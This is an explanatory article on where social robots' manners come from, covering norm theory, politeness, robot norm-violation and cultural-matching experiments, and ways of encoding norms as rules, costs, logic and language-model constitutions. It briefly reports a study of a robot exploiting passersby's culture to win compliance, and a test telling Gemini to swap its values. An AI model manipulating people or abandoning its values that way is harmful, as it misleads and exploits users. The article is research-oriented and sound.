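# How social robots get their social norms: fixed rules, learning and participation

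## What are social norms, and why does every social robot need some?

A social robot is a physical robot designed to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze or movement. Such robots greet visitors at reception desks, tutor children, keep residents company in care homes and guide travellers through stations and airports. A chatbot or an animated face on a screen may do the same work, but it is not a social robot because it has no moving body.

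Every social robot has to approach, greet, address and answer people, and any way of doing so reflects some group's manners. Speaking loudly or using a first name can be polite in one group and rude in another. The rules that determine this are social norms, which people follow because they believe that others in their group follow them and expect the same of them. Social norms cover even small details of behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk alongside rules against theft and broken promises.

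### What makes a rule a social norm

A widely used definition comes from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*. On her account, people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that a sufficiently large part of the relevant group follows it. The second, a normative expectation, is that a sufficiently large part of the group thinks they ought to follow it, and may punish them if they do not. Their behaviour can therefore change when their expectations do. The relevant group, called the reference group, can be a whole country or, in one of Bicchieri's examples, a motorcycle club whose members all wear red bandannas.

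Social norms differ from both laws and moral principles. The state writes a law down and specifies whom it binds and what the penalty is, whereas a social norm usually has no identifiable author and people enforce it with gossip, ridicule or snubs. Moral principles, by contrast, are ones people hold to whatever others do. Bicchieri's test is whether "everyone else did it" is a reasonable excuse, as it is for not paying dues but not for killing prisoners.

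Personal opinions are easy to confuse with norms. In *The Grammar of Society*, Bicchieri cites interviews with landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent an apartment to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. A robot designer would have derived a different rule from the landlords' own views than from their guesses about each other. Bicchieri predicts that people act on what they think the group expects when it conflicts with their own views.

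She also distinguishes norms from conventions, and ordinary manners include both. A convention needs only the empirical expectation. Her example is greeting strangers: people may bow, shake hands or put their palms together, and each person mostly wants to match everyone else. She models this as a game. Someone who uses the group's greeting gets a payoff of 1, and so do the others. Someone who uses a different greeting gets 0, while the others get 1 − ε, where ε is close to zero. The person who deviates bears nearly all the loss, so the others have little reason to punish them. Breaking a social norm, by contrast, leaves the others noticeably worse off, and they react. Writing on robots tends to use "norm" for both. The model needs one adjustment for a robot, because a robot has nothing to lose, and if it bows to a traveller who has put out a hand, only the traveller feels awkward.

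A robot can behave as a norm requires without holding either of the beliefs Bicchieri describes. The people around it hold those beliefs. In her example of a last survivor on an empty earth, a broken chair would still exist but norms would not, because norms consist of what people believe about one another. A robot's bow has meaning only if some group of people gives it one, so one can always ask which group does.

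### Politeness, forms of address, and the handling of space and turns

The most influential theory of politeness comes from the linguistic anthropologists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. They built a general model from a detailed study of three unrelated languages in *Universals in language usage* (1978), reissued as the book *Politeness* (1987). The theory's central idea is face, the public self-image that polite behaviour protects. Positive face is the wish for others to like and approve of who one is and what one wants. Negative face is the wish to act without interference. Many everyday acts threaten one or the other. For example, a request threatens the hearer's negative face, and a criticism threatens their positive face.

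Suppose a robot needs to get past a traveller whose suitcase blocks the way. Brown and Levinson's politeness strategies give its designer five options. The robot can say "Move the suitcase" (bald on-record). It can claim common ground, as in "Let's make some room for everyone" (positive politeness). It can apologise and hedge, as in "Sorry to trouble you, could you possibly let me past?" (negative politeness). It can hint by remarking that the corridor is rather narrow (off-record). Or it can make no request and wait. According to earlier research that Babel and colleagues (2024) summarise, people expect robots to wait when someone is in their way, and to use polite language.

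Which strategy fits depends on the weight of the threat, and Brown and Levinson give a simple sum for it:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the power the hearer has over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the act is considered to be in that culture. The greater W is, the more cautious the strategy. When a robot offers a stranger directions, D is large and R is small, but P has no obvious value. A station robot could rank as a servant, below every passenger, or as a representative of the railway, with some authority over them. The theory doesn't specify which, so the robot's designers have to decide.

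Brown and Levinson meant the model to hold for all cultures, but linguists who work on Japanese have disputed this. Matsumoto and Ide object that the model treats politeness as a speaker's free choice of tactics. Japanese speakers use honorifics even in sentences that threaten nobody's face, to acknowledge each person's place in the situation. This is called *wakimae* in Japanese, roughly "discernment".

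The objection also applies to forms of address, the words a speaker uses to address someone, such as a title, a first name or a pronoun. German speakers say "you" to one person with either "du", for friends, family and children, or "Sie", the usual form between adults who do not know each other. They have to choose one even when the sentence is harmless. A poor choice can itself offend, as when someone calls a young woman "ma'am" and she takes it as a remark about her age.

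Much of the rest of manners is nonverbal, such as how close to come to someone, when to speak and when to let others speak, and how to open and close an encounter. Bicchieri notes that foreigners find these rules hard to learn because many are unwritten prohibitions. No signs forbid staring at passers-by or touching a stranger in conversation, and when people follow these rules, they do nothing that a newcomer could observe.

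Robots often handle turn-taking badly, and the people around them adjust. In *Everything Counts* (2025), a robot cuts in with "comment" ("what") before a man named Tom has finished speaking. Tom learns to face the robot and speak in a way its sensors can handle, while his companion Ana keeps silent. When the two talk to each other, they lower their voices and Tom twists away from the robot so that it will not hear them and reply. The robot's crude practice of answering any voice it picks up thus sets a rule for how the people in the room behave.

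### A guide robot in Berlin

When a stranger stops in front of a guide robot in Berlin's main railway station or one of the city's parks, the robot has to speak in some language and at some volume. If it speaks German, it also has to use "du" or "Sie" or avoid both. A robot's default is what it does at this point, before it knows anything about the person.

Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, has tested a robot head named SEMMI, which has facial expressions and a smile. The company's *SEMMI Robot* page lists trials at Frankfurt Airport in 2018 and 2019, then at Tokyo Station, then at Berlin's main station, which receives some 300,000 passengers and visitors a day according to Deutsche Bahn's *Smart services*. The Dutch trade publication Computable reported the robot's greeting in Berlin: "Hallo, ich bin Semmi. Was kann ich für dich tun?" ("Hello, I'm Semmi. What can I do for you?").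 Someone had chosen the informal "du" over the formal "Sie". Some German adults find "du" friendly from a railway's representative, and others find it presumptuous. Railway Gazette gave the greeting of FRAnny, a sister robot at Frankfurt Airport, in English as "How can I help you?", and English doesn't require a choice between formal and informal "you".

A park makes it harder to choose how loudly a robot should speak. In *What's appropriate?!*, Lena Fiedler, who researches the ethics of robots in public spaces at the Technical University of Berlin, describes a Berlin park with joggers and cyclists on the path, two elderly women chatting on one bench, and a group of teenagers drinking and playing loud music on another. She points out that the same robot could meet both groups. A voice loud enough for the teenagers to hear over their music would sound like shouting to the two women.

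A robot can't avoid all this by keeping quiet, because ignoring someone is one of the plainest threats to positive face. A machine that rolls up to a person and stands there in silence may well seem ruder than one that says good morning. Yet the law limits when some robots can speak. Fiedler reports that existing regulations allow autonomous robots in traffic to make sounds only as warnings, and that a robot needs a special permit to speak, so without one it may not legally say "hello" on the street. Here the law conflicts with the social norm, and the robot's owner has to obey the law even if that makes the robot seem rude.

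Neutral wording doesn't avoid the problem either. "Kann ich helfen?" ("Can I help?") contains no "you", but a whole conversation built that way soon sounds stilted. Standard language also has a social meaning, which is clearest when it is compared with an alternative. In the study *Talking Like One of Us* (2024), Pepper, a humanoid robot, talked with people from northern Germany once in High German, the standard language, and once in Low German, the regional one. After each conversation, participants rated how well 18 descriptive words fitted the robot. The study therefore tested the effect of High German as well, which most robots would have used by default. However, Pepper could not understand Low German, so participants had to answer in High German even when the robot spoke Low German. Pepper also asked people their names and used them repeatedly to make the conversation more natural,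 which is another decision about how to address people.

### Why people apply manners to machines

For about thirty years the standard explanation came from an experiment that Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University published in 1994. Students took a lesson from a desktop computer and then a test, after which the computer praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated its performance on the same computer, and ten rated it on an identical computer in another room. People tend to give kinder answers when an interviewer asks about himself than when a third party asks about him, and the students seemed to treat the computer the same way. They gave an average score of 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. The researchers concluded that people apply social rules to computers automatically, without believing that computers have feelings. This idea became known as "computers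 are social actors", and much of the design of chatbots and robots is based on it.

The theory has not held up well for desktop computers, where it began. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 participants and found a score of 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat a technology socially while it is new and stop once they are used to it. Heyselaar also raises a rival explanation, that people today may assume all computers share data and so may have been polite in both rooms. Both groups scored about as high as the polite group of 1994, which is consistent with the rival explanation, though comparing Dutch participants with Stanford students three decades earlier is shaky. In a separate study of robots, *One size fits all?*, participants acted less considerately towards robots than people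 do towards other people, even after the researchers had adapted the task to robots.

All of these experiments measure how people treat machines, not what people expect from them. The expectations that Babel and colleagues describe do not depend on people being polite to the robot. A traveller who is curt with a robot can still resent it for blocking the stairs.

### Where the manners can come from

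A robot's norms, including its defaults, can be fixed, learned or participatory. Fixed norms are those that designers, companies, standards or laws set before anyone uses the robot. Learned norms are those that the robot infers from demonstrations, feedback, questions or training data. Participatory norms are those that the people affected help to choose, write or teach. These people may include bystanders, who meet the robot without choosing to use it. One robot can combine all three kinds. For example, a railway might fix the formal "Sie" as the robot's form of address, ask passengers to help write the greeting, and let the robot learn how far away people like it to stop.

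Fiedler considers two obvious policies for a robot in public and finds both flawed. Under a universal approach the robot treats everyone alike: it speaks at a fixed volume, says "sir or madam" to all and always talks in German. Those are some particular group's manners, and they exclude people who do not share them. In her view this remains true even if the designers consult the public, because the result still reflects the norms of a specific group. Under a tailored approach the robot adapts to the person, with one tone for elderly women and another for teenagers. Then it risks stereotyping. Her example is a robot that automatically addresses elderly women in German but assumes that a person of colour speaks English, which could be racist however kindly its designers meant it. (She has a further worry, that some widely accepted norms are unjust and a robot should not follow them at all.)

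How serious this dilemma is depends on what the robot adapts to. The robot in Fiedler's example relies on a group prior, a starting guess about a person based on beliefs about their group. A robot that opens in German and switches to English because the traveller answered in English has made no such guess, and bilingual ticket clerks routinely do the same. But the robot still has to choose a language for its first sentence, before the traveller has said anything. Even if it begins by asking "German or English?", it has to ask in some language, and it leaves out the traveller who speaks only Turkish.

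## How much does it matter which norms a robot follows?

A robot in Berlin that addresses a traveller with an unwanted "du" creates a practical problem for the railway if the traveller walks away or stops believing its directions. If the traveller shrugs it off, the choice between "du" and "Sie" is a matter of taste. Experimenters have tried to measure such effects by making robots break rules, omit courtesies or use another culture's manners. People react clearly when a robot steals from them or interrupts them, but there is much weaker evidence that a robot has to match its user's culture.

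### Robots that break norms

*The Unspoken Rules of Engagement* (Lawrence, 2023) describes an experiment at the University of Waterloo in Canada in which 60 people, with an average age of about 24, played a scavenger hunt against Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Each side had five turns, and participants believed they would earn two dollars for every object they found. Fetch kept to the rules with half of the participants and broke a norm on each of its last four turns with the other half. It rammed two boxes labelled "Fragile", kept searching during the participant's turn, made a loud noise in a lab where the experimenters had asked for quiet, and took a cup from the participant's bin while saying "Don't mind if I do, haha".

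In questionnaires afterwards, participants who had played the norm-breaking robot reported trusting it less (12.6 against 14.7 on a scale from 5 to 25), enjoying the game less (35.0 against 37.6 on a scale from 9 to 45) and feeling more discomfort (14.8 against 11.6 on a scale from 6 to 30). Ratings of the robot's warmth and competence did not differ significantly.

Only the result for discomfort is statistically secure. The p-values for trust and enjoyment were 0.046 and 0.042, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Lawrence compared the groups on six scales, and neither result would be significant after the standard correction for multiple tests. Who won the game is also a confound, because the norm-breaking robot often won by a single object, whereas participants usually beat the well-behaved one. Losing may have reduced participants' enjoyment regardless of how the robot behaved.

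The reactions during the game were mixed too. Video coders counted more anger in the norm-breaking group, but also more surprise and amusement. One participant was shocked that Fetch had ignored the label on the boxes, but added, "The way the robot knocked the box off was funny". Skin sensors recorded more arousal during the violations, but they can't distinguish annoyance from delight, and faulty equipment left usable data from only 25 people.

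The choice of offences is the bigger limitation when asking whose manners a robot should have. Nearly every society disapproves of theft and of damaging other people's property, so an experiment with a robot that steals provides little evidence about rules that differ between groups, such as how to greet a stranger.

In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 people talked and made joint decisions with a Pepper robot. Sometimes Pepper gave sound advice, and sometimes it broke ordinary manners by interrupting or pushed illogical suggestions. For some participants it gestured, nodded and made eye contact, while for others it stayed motionless. The errors reduced people's trust in the robot and its influence on their decisions, whether it was expressive or motionless. When the expressive robot made errors, participants with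 higher levels of oxytocin, a hormone commonly associated with bonding, trusted it less and took its advice less often.

This experiment has an advantage over the scavenger hunt because it measured what people decided as well as what they said about the robot. But it mixed bad manners with bad advice. It is sensible to ignore an adviser who makes illogical suggestions, so the result doesn't show how much harm the interruptions did by themselves.

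Lawrence's thesis also contains a systematic review, published in a journal as *The Role of Social Norms in Human–Robot Interaction* (2025). Two reviewers screened 2,686 papers and selected 69 studies published between 2006 and early 2023. Of the 204 papers they read in full, they excluded 118 for having no user study, so much of the writing on robots and norms has not involved tests with users. In the 69 studies, participants generally rated robots that followed social norms as more trustworthy, likeable and socially competent.

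People do not always apply the same norms to robots as to each other. In one study, people found a robot less intrusive when it waited for a lift at a fixed spot outside the queue, as a machine might, than when it queued like a person. In another, participants adjusted their own behaviour more when a human came too close than when a robot did. Breaking a norm may sometimes even help. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) looks at robots that swear after making a mistake, and cites earlier research suggesting that people find this more funny than offensive, at least in the United States.

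### Polite and curt robots

The largest effect in any of these experiments came from comparing a polite robot with a curt one, though politeness was probably not the only cause. Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2021), in *Exploratory evaluation of politeness in human-robot interaction*, had a robot arm set a table for 30 engineering students and 20 older adults, aged 66 to 89, in Israel. Each participant tried both a polite and a curt mode. The polite mode followed the linguist Robin Lakoff's three rules of politeness: don't impose, give options, and be friendly. In this mode, the system welcomed the user through a screen, introduced itself, asked when to set the table and with which dishes, checked that the user was satisfied, and said thank you. In the curt mode, it displayed "setting the table" and, at the end, "finish".

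The students' average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 2.2 with the curt arm and 4.2 with the polite one. Their trust rose from 3.6 to 4.3 and their enjoyment from 3.0 to 4.0. The older adults' ratings also rose, but by much less (satisfaction went from 2.8 to 3.3), and none of the differences was statistically significant.

The polite arm also did the job better. It let people choose between dishes for a meat meal and dishes for a dairy meal, which kosher households keep apart, and offered to change them afterwards. The curt arm brought the dairy dishes without asking. Kumar and colleagues note that the curt mode involved less interaction, which may have favoured the polite one. Giving options is part of politeness in Lakoff's theory, so the comparison is a fair test of that theory, but it is less useful to a designer deciding whether to add "please" and "thank you".

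Older people may still care how a robot treats them. Only half of the older adults said they had noticed a difference between the modes, compared with 29 of the 30 students. Kumar and colleagues suspect that meeting a robot arm for the first time overwhelmed the older adults. With only 20 people, the experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect. The follow-up, *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction*, covered eight studies with young and old adults, two kinds of robot, and both live and video versions of the task. Polite behaviour again improved people's view of the interaction.

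The preference for polite robots extends beyond students. In *Gender, more so than Age, Modulates Positive*, Strait, Briggs and Scheutz retested earlier findings, which came only from university participants, on a more varied group recruited online. Softened instructions still had a benefit, and the listener's gender made more difference than their age. Four studies in Lawrence's review likewise found that polite robots got better ratings and more compliance across cultures and languages.

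These results are hard to combine because researchers define politeness differently. Salem, Ziadee and Sakr (2013), in *Effects of Politeness and Interaction*, drew on Brown and Levinson's theory for a robot receptionist, Kumar and colleagues used Lakoff's rules, and Strait and colleagues looked at softening phrases. Each study used a definition of politeness chosen in advance. People in many places may well prefer a polite robot, but a designer can't infer from that whether a particular Berliner will hear the informal "du" as polite.

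*Should robots be polite?* (2023) raises the more basic objection that social uses of language are a peculiarly human ability and may not carry over to machines. The table-setting results are some evidence against this, since even an industrial arm with no face or voice got better ratings when the text on its screen was courteous. But that text also gave people a choice, which may partly explain the better ratings.

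### Matching the user's culture

Research on culturally adaptive robots often cites two distances, 65 and 85 centimetres, from *Investigating the influence of culture on proxemic behaviors for humanoid robots* (Eresha, Häring and colleagues, 2013). In the study, 12 Arab and 12 German participants each imagined a friendly conversation with two Nao robots, which are humanoids 56 centimetres tall. One Nao already stood in the room. The participant positioned the second one and then took a place in the group. The robots were switched on but did not speak or move. On average, the Arab participants stood about 66 centimetres from the robots and the Germans about 86.

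The direction of the difference fits older research on how far apart people stand when they talk, but its size is very uncertain. With 12 people in each group, the published figures are compatible with a true difference of anything from almost nothing to about 40 centimetres. The two groups also overlapped. If the distances follow a bell curve, then in more than a quarter of random pairs of one Arab and one German participant, the Arab participant would stand farther away. When participants arranged two robots to talk to each other, both groups left about 40 centimetres between them.

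Eresha and colleagues then ran a second experiment, which gets much less attention. This time the robots walked up to the participants, most of whom had taken part in the first experiment, and each person experienced them stopping at both 65 and 85 centimetres. Each group split evenly over which distance they preferred, although the Arabs should have chosen 65 and the Germans 85 if people want a robot to keep their own culture's distance. About half of the participants had not noticed any difference. Among those who had, five of six Arabs preferred the closer distance and four of seven Germans the farther one, which is at most weak evidence of a cultural preference. Regardless of culture, the people who preferred the closer distance had been less anxious about robots at the start.

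The second experiment also had problems. The robots spoke gibberish so that the content of their talk would not influence anyone, but two of the Germans thought the robots were planning an attack. Reactions like this may have hidden a real preference about distance. Still, only this experiment tested how people respond when a robot chooses the distance, which is what a designer needs to know.

*A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (Bruno, Mastrogiovanni and colleagues, 2017) opens by citing the distances of 65 and 85 centimetres as motivation for CARESSES, a project to build a culturally competent robot for elderly care. The paper says that participants placed a robot at a suitable distance from themselves, when they had actually placed themselves, and it leaves out the even split in the second experiment.

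Greetings gave a clearer result. Trovato, Zecca and colleagues (2013), in *Cross-cultural study on human-robot greeting interaction*, showed 61 Egyptian and Japanese participants what seemed to be live video calls with two robots in Tokyo. In reality they were recordings of one robot in two colour schemes. As KOBIAN, it bowed, said "Konnichi wa" and introduced itself in English with a Japanese accent. As AL-BIAN, it raised its hand, greeted people in Arabic and spoke English with an Arabic accent. Egyptians with no experience of Japan preferred AL-BIAN, and Japanese with no experience of the Middle East preferred KOBIAN. An examiner who watched for frowns and similar signs noted 0.83 per person when these Egyptians met KOBIAN and 0.06 when they met AL-BIAN. For the Japanese the figures were 0.33 for KOBIAN and 0.78 for AL-BIAN. (The same examiner ran the video, so he knew which robot was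 on the screen.)

Gesture, language and accent all changed together, so the results don't establish that a robot should bow in Japan and put its hand on its heart in Egypt. The participants' separate ratings suggest that the gesture was not always what mattered. On a five-point scale, the Egyptians liked AL-BIAN's gestures only 0.17 points more than KOBIAN's, but its English 1.39 points more, so much of their preference may have been for a robot they could understand easily. Among the Japanese, the gap was larger for gestures (0.56) than for English (0.11). Trovato and colleagues recognised the problem and proposed an experiment in which neither robot would speak the participants' own language.

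Most participants did not greet either robot back. No group answered more than 27 per cent of either robot's greetings, although participants answered up to 75 per cent of greetings from the human students who introduced the robots. One participant explained that nobody would think it impolite not to answer a robot.

A mismatch matters more if it changes what people do. *When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010) studied how far people changed their decisions after hearing a robot's recommendation. According to Lawrence's review, Chinese participants were more likely than Americans to trust a robot that made its point implicitly, by hinting, which is the more usual style in China. In an earlier experiment, which Eresha and colleagues summarise, Chinese participants rated an implicit robot as more likeable and credible, while Germans were less likely to accept its recommendations.

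Such an effect would be useful in a robot that reminds people to take their medicine. It can also benefit the robot's owner at the user's expense, because people who follow advice more readily will also follow bad advice. *A Machiavellian robot in the wild, exploiting the culture of passersby* examines this possibility using a robot that draws on people's cultural background to get more help from them in a public place.

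All of these comparisons use nationality, or a label as broad as "Arab", to stand for culture. *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* (2021), a survey of 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, found that preferences differed even within countries of similar cultural background. In Trovato and colleagues' data, the Egyptians who knew Japan and the Japanese who knew the Middle East mostly fell between the other two groups, so nationality alone would have predicted their reactions poorly. National averages can also hide communities within a country, such as the Jewish and Arab older adults in Israel whom Kumar, Halloun and colleagues compared in *Exploring the influence of culture and gender on older adults' perception* (2022).

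### Which effects are large enough to guide a design?

The experiments used different scales, so their raw scores can't be compared directly. A standardised difference solves this by dividing the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The values below are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

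| Experiment | Measure | People | Standardised difference | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, norm-breaking or norm-keeping robot | Discomfort | 60 | 0.8 | The norm-breaking robot often won |
| Same | Trust and enjoyment | 60 | 0.5 each | Same, and barely significant |
| Kumar and colleagues, polite or curt arm | Students' satisfaction | 30 | 3.1 | The polite arm also offered choices |
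| Same | Older adults' satisfaction | 20 | 0.4 | Not significant |
| Eresha and colleagues, Arab or German participants | Distance from the robots | 24 | 0.9 | No matching preference when the robots moved |

Designers should act on an effect as large as 3.1 even if courtesy accounts for only a small part of it. Asking people what they want and letting them change their minds takes little effort. The case against interrupting is also good, since Ayaz and colleagues found that robots that interrupted lost influence as well as reported trust, and nobody has a reason to want a robot that interrupts.

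The difference in distance also counts as large by the rule of thumb, but it is a poor basis for design. A robot that stopped at 75 centimetres for everyone would be only about 10 centimetres from either group's average, and individuals within each group varied by 20 centimetres or more. A designer would gain little by guessing a traveller's origins and would risk the stereotyping that Fiedler warns about. For language, by contrast, Trovato and colleagues' results support designing a robot that people can easily understand, though that was fairly obvious without an experiment. The results do not settle whether the robot should bow, and none of the experiments described here isolated a choice like the one between "du" and "Sie".

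Even the better-supported effects rest mostly on self-reports. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on humanoid robots, notes that researchers assess trust mainly by questionnaire. It cites an experiment in which a robot's failures lowered the trust people reported but didn't change how they spoke to it. A two-point drop on a trust scale may therefore mean that people will stop using the robot, or their behavior may not change at all.

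The meetings were also short, at about 10 minutes for placing the Naos and 20 for the greeting experiment. If Heyselaar is right that people treat a technology socially only while it is new, some of these effects will fade as robots become familiar. Others could grow, because a form of address that a visitor barely notices may annoy a care-home resident who hears it every morning. Lawrence's review calls for studies of repeated and long-term contact for this reason, and for more studies in which people meet a real robot instead of watching a video.

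## How do designers write norms into a robot in advance?

A designer can write a norm into a robot as a phrase the robot speaks, a condition that triggers an action, a number in the software that plans its movements, a logical formula, or an ordinary sentence given to a language model.

The simplest way to write a norm into a robot is to script a phrase. Someone wrote SEMMI's line "Was kann ich für dich tun?" ("What can I do for you?"), and every traveller hears it. The robot doesn't have to understand anything about the situation, and anyone who reads German can check the script for an unwanted "du", the informal "you".

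An if-then rule adds a condition, such as "if a person stops within two metres, play the greeting". The robot then has to detect when the condition holds. Its sensors can measure distance but not whether someone looks lost, so a designer who wants the robot to approach lost travellers has to pick a measurable sign, such as standing still in front of the departures board, which people waiting for a friend also do.

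### Distances and speeds

A robot that drives around also needs norms in its movement planner, the software that chooses its path and speed. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, propose eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (people can tell where the robot is going), politeness, social competency (it follows local conventions, such as which side to pass on), understanding of others, proactivity, and fit with the context. Politeness means not cutting people off, and saying "excuse me" when a narrow corridor forces the robot close to someone. Their illustration marks an "intimate" zone out to 0.45 metres from a person and a "personal" zone out to 1.2 metres.

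A designer can treat such a distance as a hard limit or as a cost. With costs, the planner scores every possible path and takes the cheapest. Francis and colleagues describe the first seven principles as extra objectives alongside the robot's task, and the context as what sets their weights. Put simply:

total cost = travel time + w₁ × discomfort + w₂ × impoliteness + …

Suppose the direct path past a traveller takes 10 seconds but enters their personal zone, and a detour takes 14. If the penalty for entering the zone is 3 seconds, the robot goes straight past (13 against 14). If the penalty is 6 seconds, it takes the detour (16 against 14). Francis and colleagues give an example of a changed context, in which a hospital robot is bringing an emergency drug to a doctor and politeness matters less than arriving.

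That setting of 3 or 6 is a social norm, though a railway manager reading the settings file would hardly recognise it as one. Turning a norm into numbers is also difficult. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), which turns legal rules into limits on a robot's actions, points out that one conclusion in legal logic can correspond to many different constraints on continuous movement. Somebody has to choose whether "keep a respectful distance" means, for example, 0.8 metres at a crawl or 1.5 metres at walking pace.

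### Rules in logic

Rules written in logic stay closer to the way people state norms, and a program can combine them. Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, explain how this could work in DIARC, a software architecture for robots that talk with people. Each rule has the form

f ∧ c ⟹ a, with confidence [α, β]

Here f is a feature the robot perceives, c is the context, and a is an action that the object makes possible or appropriate. The sign ∧ means "and". The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and express how far to trust the rule. If both are 1, the rule always holds. If α is 0 and β is 1, the robot has no information about whether the rule holds.

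In their example, someone in a kitchen asks the robot for something to cut a tomato. One rule, which has confidence [0.8, 1], is that a robot in a kitchen can cut with an object that has a sharp edge. The robot's vision system gives a confidence of 0.95 that the knife has a sharp edge, and the robot is certain (1.0) that it is in a kitchen. The product of 0.95, 1.0 and 0.8 is 0.76, so the robot concludes with confidence [0.76, 1] that the knife will do. Other rules of the same form cover manners. The robot should hold a knife by the blade and offer the handle, but it may hold the handle if the blade is dirty.

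Before each action, the program also checks whether the plan resembles anything objectionable. It compares the structure of the plan (who approaches whom, carrying what, with or without a warning) with that of situations in its memory. The example has three: an attacker hits someone from behind with a baseball bat, someone surprises a person with flowers, and someone carrying a hot saucepan warns the people they pass. A plan to carry a knife while walking up behind a person scores 0.4465 for similarity to the attack, 0.4285 for the flowers and 0.2910 for the saucepan. Because the closest match is an assault, the program changes the plan so that the robot speaks before it approaches. The saucepan then becomes the closest match, and the robot goes ahead.

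The attack scored only 0.018 higher than the flowers. The program considers only the closest match, so if the flowers had scored slightly higher, the robot would have approached the person from behind with a knife without giving a warning. Sarathy and colleagues present the program as a proof of concept and did not test it with users.

Norms prescribe what is obligatory, permitted or prohibited, and deontic logic is the branch of logic that deals with these notions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of norm within it. Regulative norms govern what someone must or may do. Constitutive norms have the form "in context Y, A counts as B". A guide robot needs both kinds, because it can't follow a rule about people who ask for help until it has a rule about what counts as asking.

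### When two rules conflict

Suppose the designer of the Berlin guide robot writes three rules:

1. If a person stops and faces the robot, greeting them aloud is obligatory.
2. If two people are talking to each other, speaking to them is forbidden.
3. If a person is heading for a hazard, warning them aloud is obligatory.

Two travellers, deep in conversation, walk towards a wet floor. Rules 2 and 3 both apply, but the robot can't obey both. The designer can settle this by ranking the rules, with 3 above 2 and 2 above 1. The program lists the rules that apply, starts with the highest, and drops any lower rule that contradicts it, so the robot calls out "Vorsicht, nasser Boden!" ("Careful, wet floor!"). Logicians call a rule like number 2 defeasible, meaning it holds unless something stronger overrides it. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) uses the same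 method for groups of software agents, which follow the highest-priority rule that applies.

Rules 1 and 2 will conflict more often, and ranking them works less well. If the two travellers stop in front of the robot and look at it while they go on talking, the robot stays silent and seems to ignore them, whereas a human clerk would nod. If the designer changes "greeting them aloud" to "acknowledging them", the robot can satisfy both rules by nodding, so rewording a rule can be better than ranking it.

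The best-known ranked rules for robots are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, from his 1942 story "Runaround": do not harm humans, obey them unless that causes harm, and protect yourself unless that conflicts with the first two. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, retell how the robot Speedy is ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous pool and runs in circles around it. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have gone into the pool, because obedience outranks self-protection. But in the story the laws vary in strength, and the casually given order only balances Speedy's unusually strong drive to protect itself.

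Weighing considerations against each other can also be done deliberately. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation*, model how harshly a robot should rebuke someone who breaks a norm. The value of a remark is the sum of a moral part and a social part:

moral part = Σ ( |Sₐ − Sᵢ| − |Sₐ − S꜀| )

social part = − Σ ( Iᵢ × F )

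Both sums run over everyone who hears the remark, including the offender. Sₐ is how serious the offence really is, Sᵢ is how serious listener i thinks it is, and S꜀ is how serious the remark makes it sound. Iᵢ is how much the offender cares about looking good to listener i, and F is how much the remark threatens the offender's face.

For example, suppose a traveller lights a cigarette under a no-smoking sign while a companion watches. The offence rates 6 out of 10, but the smoker thinks it is a 2 and the companion a 3. A blunt remark conveys 6 and has a face threat of 2, while a gentle one conveys 4 and has a face threat of 0.5. If I is 1 for both listeners, the blunt remark scores 7 − 4 = 3 and the gentle one 3 − 1 = 2, so the robot is blunt. If the companion is the smoker's boss and I is 3 for the companion, the blunt remark scores 7 − 8 = −1 and the gentle one 3 − 2 = 1, so the robot is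 gentle.

Wen and Williams call their model naive. The formula adds the same amount for each extra listener, although losing face in front of 112 people is hardly worse than losing it in front of 102. Someone who has been insulted may not want a robot to speak up for them. The formula also requires a value for how serious the offence "really" is, which assumes that somebody has already settled the norm. Wen and Williams leave open where robots should get that knowledge, but suggest asking the communities concerned.

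### Written constitutions

Designers can write norms as ordinary sentences for robots that run on language models. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a list of such sentences a constitution, and the robot's software puts this list before each request to the model. The researchers also had models write the rules.

The process starts with an ordinary photograph that a robot or a person took while working in a home or office. A model that handles both images and text suggests a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change. The first model then describes possible situations, lists good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules against the bad ones. One of these rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". A merging step then goes through thousands of rules and adds each one to a list only if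 the list doesn't already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict.

A model amends a rule by generating a case in which the rule gives the wrong result, rewriting the rule to handle that case, and repeating the process. For example, Asimov's First Law, taken literally, would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because cutting a patient injures them. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

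For the test, the model read a situation and an instruction and judged whether the instruction broke the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues then counted how often its answers matched human judgements of whether the instruction was undesirable. They repeated the test after telling the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still to obey the constitution. These are some of the results, all with the model Gemini 1.5 Pro:

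| Constitution | Length in characters | Agreement, normal | Agreement, values swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
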